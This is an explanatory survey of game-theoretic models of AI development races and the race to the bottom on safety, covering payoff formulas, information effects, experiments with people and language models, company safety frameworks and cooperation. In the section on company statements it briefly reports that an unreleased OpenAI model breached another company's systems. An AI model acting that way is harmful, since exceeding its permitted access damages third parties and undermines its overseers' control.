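# Game-theoretic models of AI races and the race to the bottom on safety

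## Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race that rewards cutting safety

An AI race is a competition in which companies or states each try to be the first to build a very capable AI system. Researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Whoever finishes first takes most of the gain, but if the winning system is unsafe, everyone suffers the disaster. Precautions also slow development, so a careful developer falls behind a careless one. This creates a race to the bottom, in which each developer has a reason to cut its precautions because the others cut theirs, until all of them take more risk than they would choose jointly.

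Three terms from game theory recur in this literature. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, whether that is restraint or racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the example of two hunters who each get 4 if they hunt a stag together, 3 from hunting hare alone, and nothing from waiting for the stag while the partner chases hares. Joint racing is the only equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, but a trust dilemma also has a better one, joint restraint. Players in a trust dilemma lack confidence in each other, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in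 *The Manhattan Trap* that inspections could supply it without changing anyone's payoffs.

The best-known formal model of the race to the bottom in AI comes from *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report in October 2013, and the journal *AI and Society* published a version in 2016. Later modellers still start from the model, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) call it foundational in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

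### The set-up

In the model, n teams race to build AI. Each has a fixed capability, which is its ability to build AI before any allowance for safety. This capability is a random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

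A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0 (a rival's success is as good as one's own) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster). At e = 0.4, a rival's safe win is 40% as bad as a disaster.

Full precautions always lower a team's score by one unit, so µ measures the spread of ability relative to that loss. If µ is 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions gains ten times the largest possible gap in ability. If µ is 10, it gains only a tenth of the largest gap, and ability mostly decides the race.

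Teams have a reason to keep s above zero, because the winner gets the prize only if its system works, and a team that wins with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. In equilibrium, each team weighs a better chance of winning against a less valuable win, and the level of safety it chooses depends on what the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities.

### Equilibrium when no team knows any capability

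In the first case, no team knows even its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real state of AI research in 2013, because organisations knew their resources and staff but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since the teams are in identical positions, they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave a sliver ε off its safety level. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning safely instead of watching a rival win safely is worth s − (1 − e)s, which is se, so the expected gain is ε × se/µ. Against this, the team was going to win anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. In equilibrium the two cancel:

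se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en), capped at 1.

An example with five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1 shows how one team's cut in safety leads to further cuts. If all five took full precautions, each would win a fifth of the time and have an expected payoff of 0.20. If one team alone cut its safety level to s = 0.9, it would win a quarter of the time and its expected payoff would rise to 0.225. Its best choice is to cut further, to about 0.70. Once the others have done the same, the best response is about 0.55, then about 0.475, with smaller and smaller cuts as safety approaches 0.4, the equilibrium given by the formula. There, each team still wins a fifth of the time, but its expected payoff is only 0.08.

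As in a prisoner's dilemma, all five teams would prefer joint full safety, but none can maintain it alone. The game is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, though, because each team's best safety level depends on what its rivals do.

### Equilibrium when teams know their own capability, or everyone's

With private information, a team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. It wins if every other team has a lower capability, which happens with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. The reasoning runs as before, with one complication. Slightly more capable rivals spend part of their extra ability on safety, so their scores lie closer together than their capabilities do, and a small cut overtakes more of them. If s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability, gain and cost balance when

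se(n − 1)/(1 − s′) = x, which gives s = x/(en − e + 1), capped at 1.

Strong teams can afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble.

With public information, everyone knows everyone's capability, and only the leader and the closest follower matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability D and its safety level s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety below s − D. But winning at a very low safety level is worth little, and the follower could instead let the leader win and collect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if the follower's safety level can stay above (1 − e)s. Both conditions can hold at once only when s − D is greater than (1 − e)s, that is, when s is greater than D/e. The leader accordingly sets

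s = D/e, capped at 1.

Any higher, and the follower would jump ahead. Any lower, and the leader would be adding risk for nothing.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recovers this result as a limiting case of its own model and shows that, below the cap, the follower's safety level is (1 − e)D/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader sets its safety level at 0.5 and the follower at 0.2. Their scores are then equal, and the leader wins the tie. The leader doesn't add precautions because it would then fall behind the follower.

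In all three cases the most capable team wins, just as it would if every team took full precautions. The cuts to safety therefore increase the risk without changing which team wins.

### How large the risk is

Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the probability of disaster:

- No information: 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en.
- Private information: 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) while µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) from there on.
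- Public information: 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) while µ is below e. From there on, add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

For two teams (n = 2) with µ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is zero with no information, because µ = en. The risk is 2²/(3 × 2²), or one third, with private information and 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or five twelfths, with public information. The table compares this case with five others.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | No information | Private | Public |
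|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Nobody has measured µ or e, so these percentages are not estimates for the real world. At most, the direction of each factor's effect carries over.

### Capability and enmity

A higher µ lowers the risk of disaster, except where the risk is already zero. When ability matters much more than corner-cutting, teams gain little by cutting safety. As µ approaches zero, the equilibrium safety level does too, and disaster becomes nearly certain. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can change µ much, because it depends largely on the technology. Their one suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which recklessness adds little speed.

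Lower enmity also makes the race safer. Halving it in the two-team example lowers the risk from 33% to 19% under private information and from 42% to 23% under public information. Enmity also looks easier to influence through policy. "Racing to the Precipice" mentions building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects as ways to reduce it.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to analyse a pledge, made in advance by every developer, to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Losing is then less bad, because part of the prize goes to something the loser also values, so the teams behave as if enmity had fallen. Suppose firms pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they regard as only 20% as bad as a disaster. For two teams with µ = 2, e = 1 and public information, effective enmity drops to about 0.56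 and the risk from 42% to about 25%. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.29 to 0.49, so the pledge is in the firms' own interest if all of them sign. Its weak point is enforcement, because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

### The number of teams

Adding teams usually increases the danger. In the main example, going from two teams to five raises the risk in the no-information case from zero to 60%, because each team is less likely to win anyway and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

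The exception is private information, where each team knows only its own capability and adding teams can lower the risk. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3.0% to 1.3%. Only weak teams cut safety in this case, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely with every team that joins. Under public information, the same change more than doubles the risk, because having more teams makes it more likely that one is close behind the leader. Armstrong and colleagues do not recommend splitting teams up on this basis, because the exception holds only in particular conditions and the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

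### Information

The result that drew the most attention is that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing as when they know something, because a team that knows nothing can't tell whether it is weak enough to need to take risks.

The comparison between private and public information is less clear-cut, but public information is more dangerous when µ is large. Under public information, danger arises whenever the second team is close to the first, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. Under private information, danger requires every team to be weak at once, and that chance shrinks much faster, as 1/µⁿ.

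When µ and e are both low, the order can reverse, making private information riskier than public information. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 56% under private information and 42% under public information. No team in the private case is capable enough to choose a safety level above two thirds. In the public case, the leading team chooses full safety if its lead is at least 0.5, which happens in a quarter of races. At the highest enmity, e = 1, the two formulas give identical risks for any µ up to 1. The abstract's claim that danger increases the more teams know is therefore stronger than the report's formulas justify. They support it for the step from no information to some, but only over part of the parameter range for the step from private to public.

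These are also averages over many possible races, and public information makes some of those races perfectly safe. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, a quarter of public-information races have a lead of at least 1, and in those races the leader takes every precaution. The average is bad because the winner's safety level falls to zero as the lead shrinks to zero, which makes near-ties very dangerous.

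That makes the result hard to apply to policy. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might share more when capability and enmity are both low and keep their knowledge secret when either is high, but they add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need.

### The assumptions behind the results

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) makes the practical lessons conditional on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's simplifications could affect whether they do.

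Each team chooses its safety level once, at the same time as the others. Teams cannot respond to a rival's slowdown by slowing down too, or punish a rival for speeding up, as players can in later models. The ratchet described above illustrates how teams might reach the equilibrium, but the game has no such sequence of moves.

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it directly affects the result about information. Near-ties are so dangerous because even the smallest cut in safety can decide the winner. Later models in which luck partly determines the winner weaken the incentive to make that cut.

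In the model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the losers' recklessness does no harm in itself. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption in their own model but note that in reality a loser might still build its own system after the race.

Enmity cannot exceed 1, which excludes teams that would rather see a disaster than a rival's triumph. This limit does not cap how bad a disaster can be, though it is easy to misread it that way. Roussel and colleagues come close to this misreading when they present their model as departing from the 2016 one by allowing a disaster to be worse than winning is good. They value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a disaster at −C. Shifting and rescaling these values so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe win is still worth 1 gives the older model with e = W/(1 + C). If a disaster is nine times as bad as victory is good and W is at its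 maximum of 1, enmity is 0.1. The original model can therefore represent players who dread a disaster far more than defeat, and it implies that they will race much more safely.

The model's results depend most on the assumption that every precaution slows a team down. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage questioned this assumption in comments reproduced in *Superintelligence 28*, an online reading-group post about Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He argued that customers may reward careful companies, and that systems that work closely with people over long periods may need to be safe to be useful. One participant replied that such cases need no intervention, and that effort should go to cases where incentives discourage safety. That is a fair reason to study the model, but it leaves open how much of real AI development the model describes. When a precaution makes a system more capable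 as well as safer, skipping it lowers a team's score, so the race creates no pressure to skip it.

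## Later models and an experiment on whether competition lowers safety

### Races that luck can partly decide

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, even the smallest lead wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep most of that model but let luck help decide the winner. Two states compete, and each has a performance k, which is its capability minus its safety level. State i beats state j with probability

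exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)).

Here m measures how decisive the race is, meaning how surely a small lead in performance wins it. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.1 wins 52.5% of the time at m = 1 and 73% of the time at m = 10. In the limit of infinite m, the leader always wins, which gives the 2016 model.

Luck reduces the incentive to cut corners. If two states are equally capable and know it, each wins half the time. If one of them lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by εm/4. As in the 2016 model, winning rather than losing to the rival is worth se, where e is enmity. The better chance of winning therefore raises the state's expected payoff by εmse/4, while the added risk of disaster lowers it by ε/2. These effects balance at s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With e at its maximum of 1, both states choose a safety level of 0.2 at m = 10,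 0.5 at m = 4, and full safety at m = 2 or below. In the 2016 model, the same two states would take no precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states know nothing about capabilities, or know only their own, risk rises with m unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that risk is higher at very large m than at very small m. In their simulations, risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once m passes about 20.

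Adding luck also changes the earlier result about information. Public information is dangerous when states are nearly tied, which is also when a little luck matters most, so the danger fades quickly as m falls. Under private information, the danger comes from weak states that gamble, and the gap between winner and loser is typically wide. A little luck then hardly changes who wins, so precautions recover slowly as m falls.

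Public information is therefore safer than private information except when m is high. In the worked example of Emery-Xu and colleagues (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), private information becomes safer above about m = 6. Even then, public information may add little risk. At the same values, the 2016 formulas, which do not account for luck, give a risk of 49% with either public or private information.

Their historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their arsenal, the US Air Force believed them, and the United States rushed to catch up although it was not behind. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The example shows how secrecy can frighten a state into racing, but it concerns the number of missiles each side built rather than the care taken in building them. Gan (2026) notes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier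 AI* that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, so openness may also help when rivals try to agree on restraint.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, so the loser's safety level can count for up to half of the total. Each state then benefits less from its own precautions, because some of the benefit arrives only if the rival wins. For example, if no state knows any capability, e = 1, and both sides count equally, the safety level falls from 0.6 to 0.3. When states know their capabilities, safety also suffers because the loser is usually the weaker state, which took fewer precautions. AI companies release their systems side by side, so this more dangerous version is probably closer to their situation than the original.

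### Safer technology and riskier use

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper, shows how research that makes a technology safer can fail as a remedy for races that push developers to accept too much risk. In its model, two states gain technical knowledge by chance over time. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version of the technology, choosing how powerful it is. A more powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster.

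Making a version safer lowers the risk for anyone who was already going to use it. It can also lead a state to use a version it would otherwise have held back, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose a state is using a mild version with a 2% risk of disaster because the powerful version carries a 20% risk. If research halves the powerful version's risk and the state switches to it, the risk of disaster rises from 2% to 10%.

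Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues find that this level is lower when enmity is high. Bitter rivals need little encouragement to use the powerful version, so making it safer is more likely to reduce the total risk. Safety research is more likely to increase the risk among milder rivals, who hold back for longer.

In the 2016 model with public information, a race is most dangerous when it is nearly tied. In Stafford and colleagues' model, if enmity is high, the greater danger can come from a capable state that has fallen somewhat behind, and the risk drops when that state catches up. They compare it to a runner who can still win, but only by cutting a corner. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. When enmity is only moderate, or the laggard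 has little chance even if it cuts corners, the laggard holds back and the race becomes more dangerous when it catches up.

### The number of competitors

Adding teams usually raised the risk in the 2016 model. Later modellers disagree about whether that is right, and the answer affects whether regulators should welcome mergers between AI companies.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger fraction into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

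Above a critical market size, the firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work. A disaster would harm a firm whether or not it raced, so if others are racing, it may as well try to win. This could explain why some company leaders warn about AI while investing heavily in it, although a leader who believed their own company was unusually careful would behave the same way.

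The same critical size matters for proposals to limit computing power. Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at this size. With few firms, more resources may make the race safer because each firm has enough to work on both speed and safety, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk.

A year earlier, one of the same authors had reached a different conclusion about the number of competitors. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that further competitors reduce it. Each player chooses how loosely to restrain its technology. A disaster occurs if any player's looseness exceeds an unknown threshold, so the loosest player alone determines the risk. If no disaster occurs, the players use their systems to compete for a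 prize, and looser systems are stronger. A player with looseness x wins with probability xᵅ divided by the sum of xᵅ over all players, so α has much the same effect as decisiveness. Each player's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, 0 if it loses and π if it wins.

Any player more careful than the least careful one gains by relaxing to the same level, because this adds strength without adding risk. All players therefore end up equally careful, and whether a given level of caution can last depends on the player who most wants to win. A lone developer has no one to beat, so it has no reason to take avoidable risks.

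Suppose the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a disaster, and risk rises in proportion to looseness. With two players, the best equilibrium has a 6.7% risk of disaster at α = 3 and a 42% risk at α = 30. With five players, Polborn's formula gives 4.5% and 32%. The formula ensures only that no player gains from a small departure from equilibrium. Ensuring the same for large departures raises the figures to about 4.7% and 38%, which are still lower than with two players. The risk is lower because a slight loosening is less likely to beat four rivals than one, while a disaster is just as bad for each player.

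These are the best equilibria. Complete recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a player who alone shows restraint gives up strength without making anyone safer. Polborn relies on an argument that players will naturally settle on the best equilibrium, which seems less certain as more players have to do so at once.

Several assumptions separate the two conclusions:

- **Resources.** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, so splitting the industry leaves each firm with less. Polborn's players have no budget, and restraint costs them nothing except competitive strength.
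- **Source of the risk.** For Polborn, a new player who is as careful as the others adds no risk. If every system carried its own separate chance of causing a disaster, the extra systems could outweigh the extra care.
- **Value of the prize.** Polborn's result requires that winning be worth no more than a disaster costs. If it is worth more, going from two players to three can increase the risk.
- **Form of the contest.** Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to arrive first. In Polborn's model all the players already have a working system, and they compete on strength.

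Merging five firms into two would lower the risk in the 2026 model but raise it in Polborn's. AI developers face tight limits on computing power and staff, which favours the 2026 model, but they also sell competing systems at the same time, as Polborn's players do. Neither model settles whether real mergers would raise or lower the risk.

### An experiment with human players

All of these results assume that players work out their best reply. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people actually play. Participants were paired online, and each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each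 round, for an average of nine rounds.

Unsafe also paid better in the short run. When one player chose Unsafe and the other Safe, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 units and the Safe player 0.6. Two Safe players earned 1 each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Winners, but not losers, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

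The main regression covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The last two columns of the table give the average earnings, in units, of each player in a pair that always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting data. They expected a maximum risk of 90% to produce more Safe choices than one of 60%, and they expected participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis.

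The rules of the game may explain why the maximum setback risk mattered so little. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize, so a player could win while facing a risk far below the maximum. In a nine-round race, that move carried a setback risk of about 7% when the maximum was 60%, and 10% when it was 90%.

Participants chose Unsafe more often in the 10% version, but the researchers added it in a later wave, and 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices also disappears in the main regression. The 10% version is a poor example of a race to the bottom in any case, since two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe.

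In exploratory analysis, which the researchers devised after seeing that their hypotheses had failed, participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In one of the simpler regressions, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, the effect was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

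The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Race position is significant in only one of the four main regressions that include it, and that estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen Safe. In two of the others, the estimate is in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race, not just the previous round.

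The experiment's main limit as evidence about AI laboratories is that the risk was private. A winner who chose Unsafe could lose only their own earnings, whereas in the models the race to the bottom is a problem because the danger is shared. The participants also decided within two minutes, for a bonus of at most £5, with no colleagues, regulators or customers to answer to. The experiment makes it plausible that people match a rival's risky move even when they alone bear the risk, but it can't show how often a laboratory would do so.

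Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the two-player game with seven language models. In the first five rounds, the models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% for people. The researchers tested comprehension only on an eighth, smaller model, which recalled the rules almost perfectly but often lost track of the race, so the seven models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the game.

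### What companies have written about their rivals

Some AI companies have stated in writing how they might respond to rivals. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced changes to the company's main policy on severe risks, including that OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

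If OpenAI kept to that last condition and stayed more careful than the rival it was responding to, it would limit the race to the bottom, because the rival would have no excuse for another cut in safety. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions, while under pressure to compete.

In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The rewrite came after one of OpenAI's unreleased models breached another company's systems.

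Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, has argued that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept advancing. The firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reason similarly, racing because their own withdrawal would not remove the danger.

Such statements show that companies consider their rivals' conduct when they set safety rules, but not that any company has spent less on safety. A company can have a clause like OpenAI's and never use it, or cut its safety budget without having one. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports closer to actual behaviour, that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. Those reports concern time rather than money, and a shorter review is not necessarily weaker if automated tests do more of the work. Showing that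 competition lowered safety spending would require several years of figures on each company's spending on safety and capability, with safety cuts that followed a rival's move and had no better explanation.

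## Whether rivals can slow down together

Kaplan's argument is about a company that holds back alone, but rivals might instead agree to hold back together. In a prisoner's dilemma, that agreement would need penalties, whereas in a trust dilemma, each rival would mainly need reassurance that the others will hold back too.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries trying to build AGI. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from safety. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability x, below one half. If either country accelerates, both suffer a disaster loss c.

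Accelerating against a restrained rival therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings a loss of c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and a trust dilemma if c is larger.

Roussel and colleagues also find that the severity of a disaster determines which game the rivals are playing. A simplified version of their model illustrates how severe a disaster must be to change the game. Two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. Racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster that reduces each rival's payoff by C, and a rival that races always beats one that pauses.

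| You | Rival | Your expected payoff | C = 1 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race | Pause | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| Pause | Race | −0.15C | −0.15 | −1.50 |
| Race | Race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.28 | −1.08 |

If your rival pauses, pausing is better when C exceeds about 2.3. If your rival races, you face the same 15% risk whatever you do, so racing is better at any C. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when C is below that threshold and a trust dilemma when it is above.

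Luck can change the best reply to a racing rival. In the full model of Roussel and colleagues, a paused state sometimes wins, and its safe system then replaces a risky one, so pausing lowers the risk even when the rival races. Under their formulas, for equal rivals at a decisiveness of m = 10, a joint pause is stable from C = 1.6, and pausing is the best reply even to a racing rival from about C = 8.9. At m = 5, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

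Unequal rivals may choose differently. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both made the same choice, again at m = 10. That state pauses at any C, but the weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.9, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning.

"Pausing" in this model means taking every precaution, and a state that pauses can still win the whole prize. A real moratorium would also postpone the prize. If the wait halved its value, the threshold in the illustration would rise from 2.3 to 4. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and safety summits since 2023 to argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly. These are signs of concern, but they don't show whether any government's C is above the threshold.

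Repetition might make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose again in every round until one of them builds AGI, and earn returns on ordinary AI progress in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and the countries earn more in the meantime when both hold back than when both accelerate, each can deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently in response. The threat works only if each country can detect when the other accelerates.

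*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, presents a series of US–China models that starts from a prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play makes the competition more intense, but conditions for cooperation can appear once the models include risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

### Why a worse disaster may not deter a race

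Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the size of the disaster has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. This is because, as in the bottom two rows of the table, a larger C lowers both payoffs equally when the rival is racing.

In Tan's model, deploying a system costs I. The system works safely with probability π, and is then worth V to whoever deployed it. If the loser gets nothing, the payoffs are:

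- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)C − I
- Following: −(1 − π)C

The disaster term is the same in both, so a state prefers to deploy first whenever πV is greater than I. With I = 1 and π = 0.85, this holds for any V above 1.18. But deploying has a positive expected value only if πV is greater than I plus the expected cost of disaster, which requires a V above 4.7 if C is 20 and above 18.8 if C is 100. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", where states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger C widens this region by raising its upper end, without making anyone deploy sooner.

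Tan's result depends on comparing the payoff from deploying first with the payoff from following a rival that deploys, which leaves out the case where nobody has deployed yet. Tan defends this on the grounds that the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan's covers a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. The two findings are therefore compatible. The prospect of a severe disaster can make a joint pause stable, but it gives a state no reason to pause alone if its rival will carry on anyway and the pause does not reduce the risk.

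Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose C is 10 and a state puts its own chance of success at 85% and its rival's at 80%. The value of V at which it prefers to deploy first then falls from 1.18 to 0.59, because deploying also prevents a riskier deployment by the rival. Both states can believe they are the more careful one, although at least one must be wrong.

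Tan's remedies make the two payoffs differ again. One is to have developers post collateral that they forfeit if they deploy without independent safety certification, which raises the cost of going first. Another is to share the prize, as in the windfall pledge that Bova and colleagues studied. An equal split removes the reason to go first.

### When two firms can pace themselves

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when profit-seeking firms would pace themselves without government intervention. Pacing means holding capability growth to the speed at which safety advances. In the paper's model, rivals adjust their speed continuously and respond to each other. The paper followed a call in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for companies to slow capability development so that safety work could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis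 of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

Two firms each choose how fast to advance their technology, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm controls. There is no risk while the more capable firm's technology stays at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, which is the rate at which a disaster occurs given that none has happened yet. The hazard can grow as that technology moves further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

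Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's capability at rate β, which is smaller than α. Firms discount future profit at rate r. Because the hazard can change during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the safety threshold worth the same to the firms.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β). If both race, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms face the hazard. Joint racing therefore yields a higher payoff when the effective hazard is below the difference between these growth rates, (1 − g)(α − β). The firms can't sustain pacing in that case, because a firm that races forever gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does.

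A higher cutoff comes from the case of a firm leading a rival that will never slow down. By slowing from full speed to g, the leader gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α but avoids the hazard while it stays ahead, because only the more capable firm's technology creates risk. If the effective hazard is above (1 − g)α, the leader gains from a brief slowdown even against this rival, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race at all times.

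Fudenberg and Koh give an example with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Which of the two strategies is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing only |

At an effective hazard of 0.9, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 0.40 to each firm, per unit of its initial profit, while joint racing is worth 1/(0.9 + r − α + β) = 0.345. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone, so they face a trust dilemma in continuous time. If a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing, the firm gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

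Before pacing can begin, the leader has to give up its lead by waiting at the safety threshold while the follower races to catch up. If capability is already far above safety, both firms keep racing under this strategy, because technology above the threshold would stay dangerous during a pause and a long wait would sacrifice too much growth. Rivals can therefore agree to pace more easily before capability gets far ahead of safety.

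Faster safety progress favours pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.2 and 0.4. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster. Pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about harm to everyone else.

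### Hidden progress and trust

Firms often have more capable systems internally than they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and a rival can't see the capability during that lag. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can then build a lead before its rival responds, and the rival can't erase that lead by racing later.

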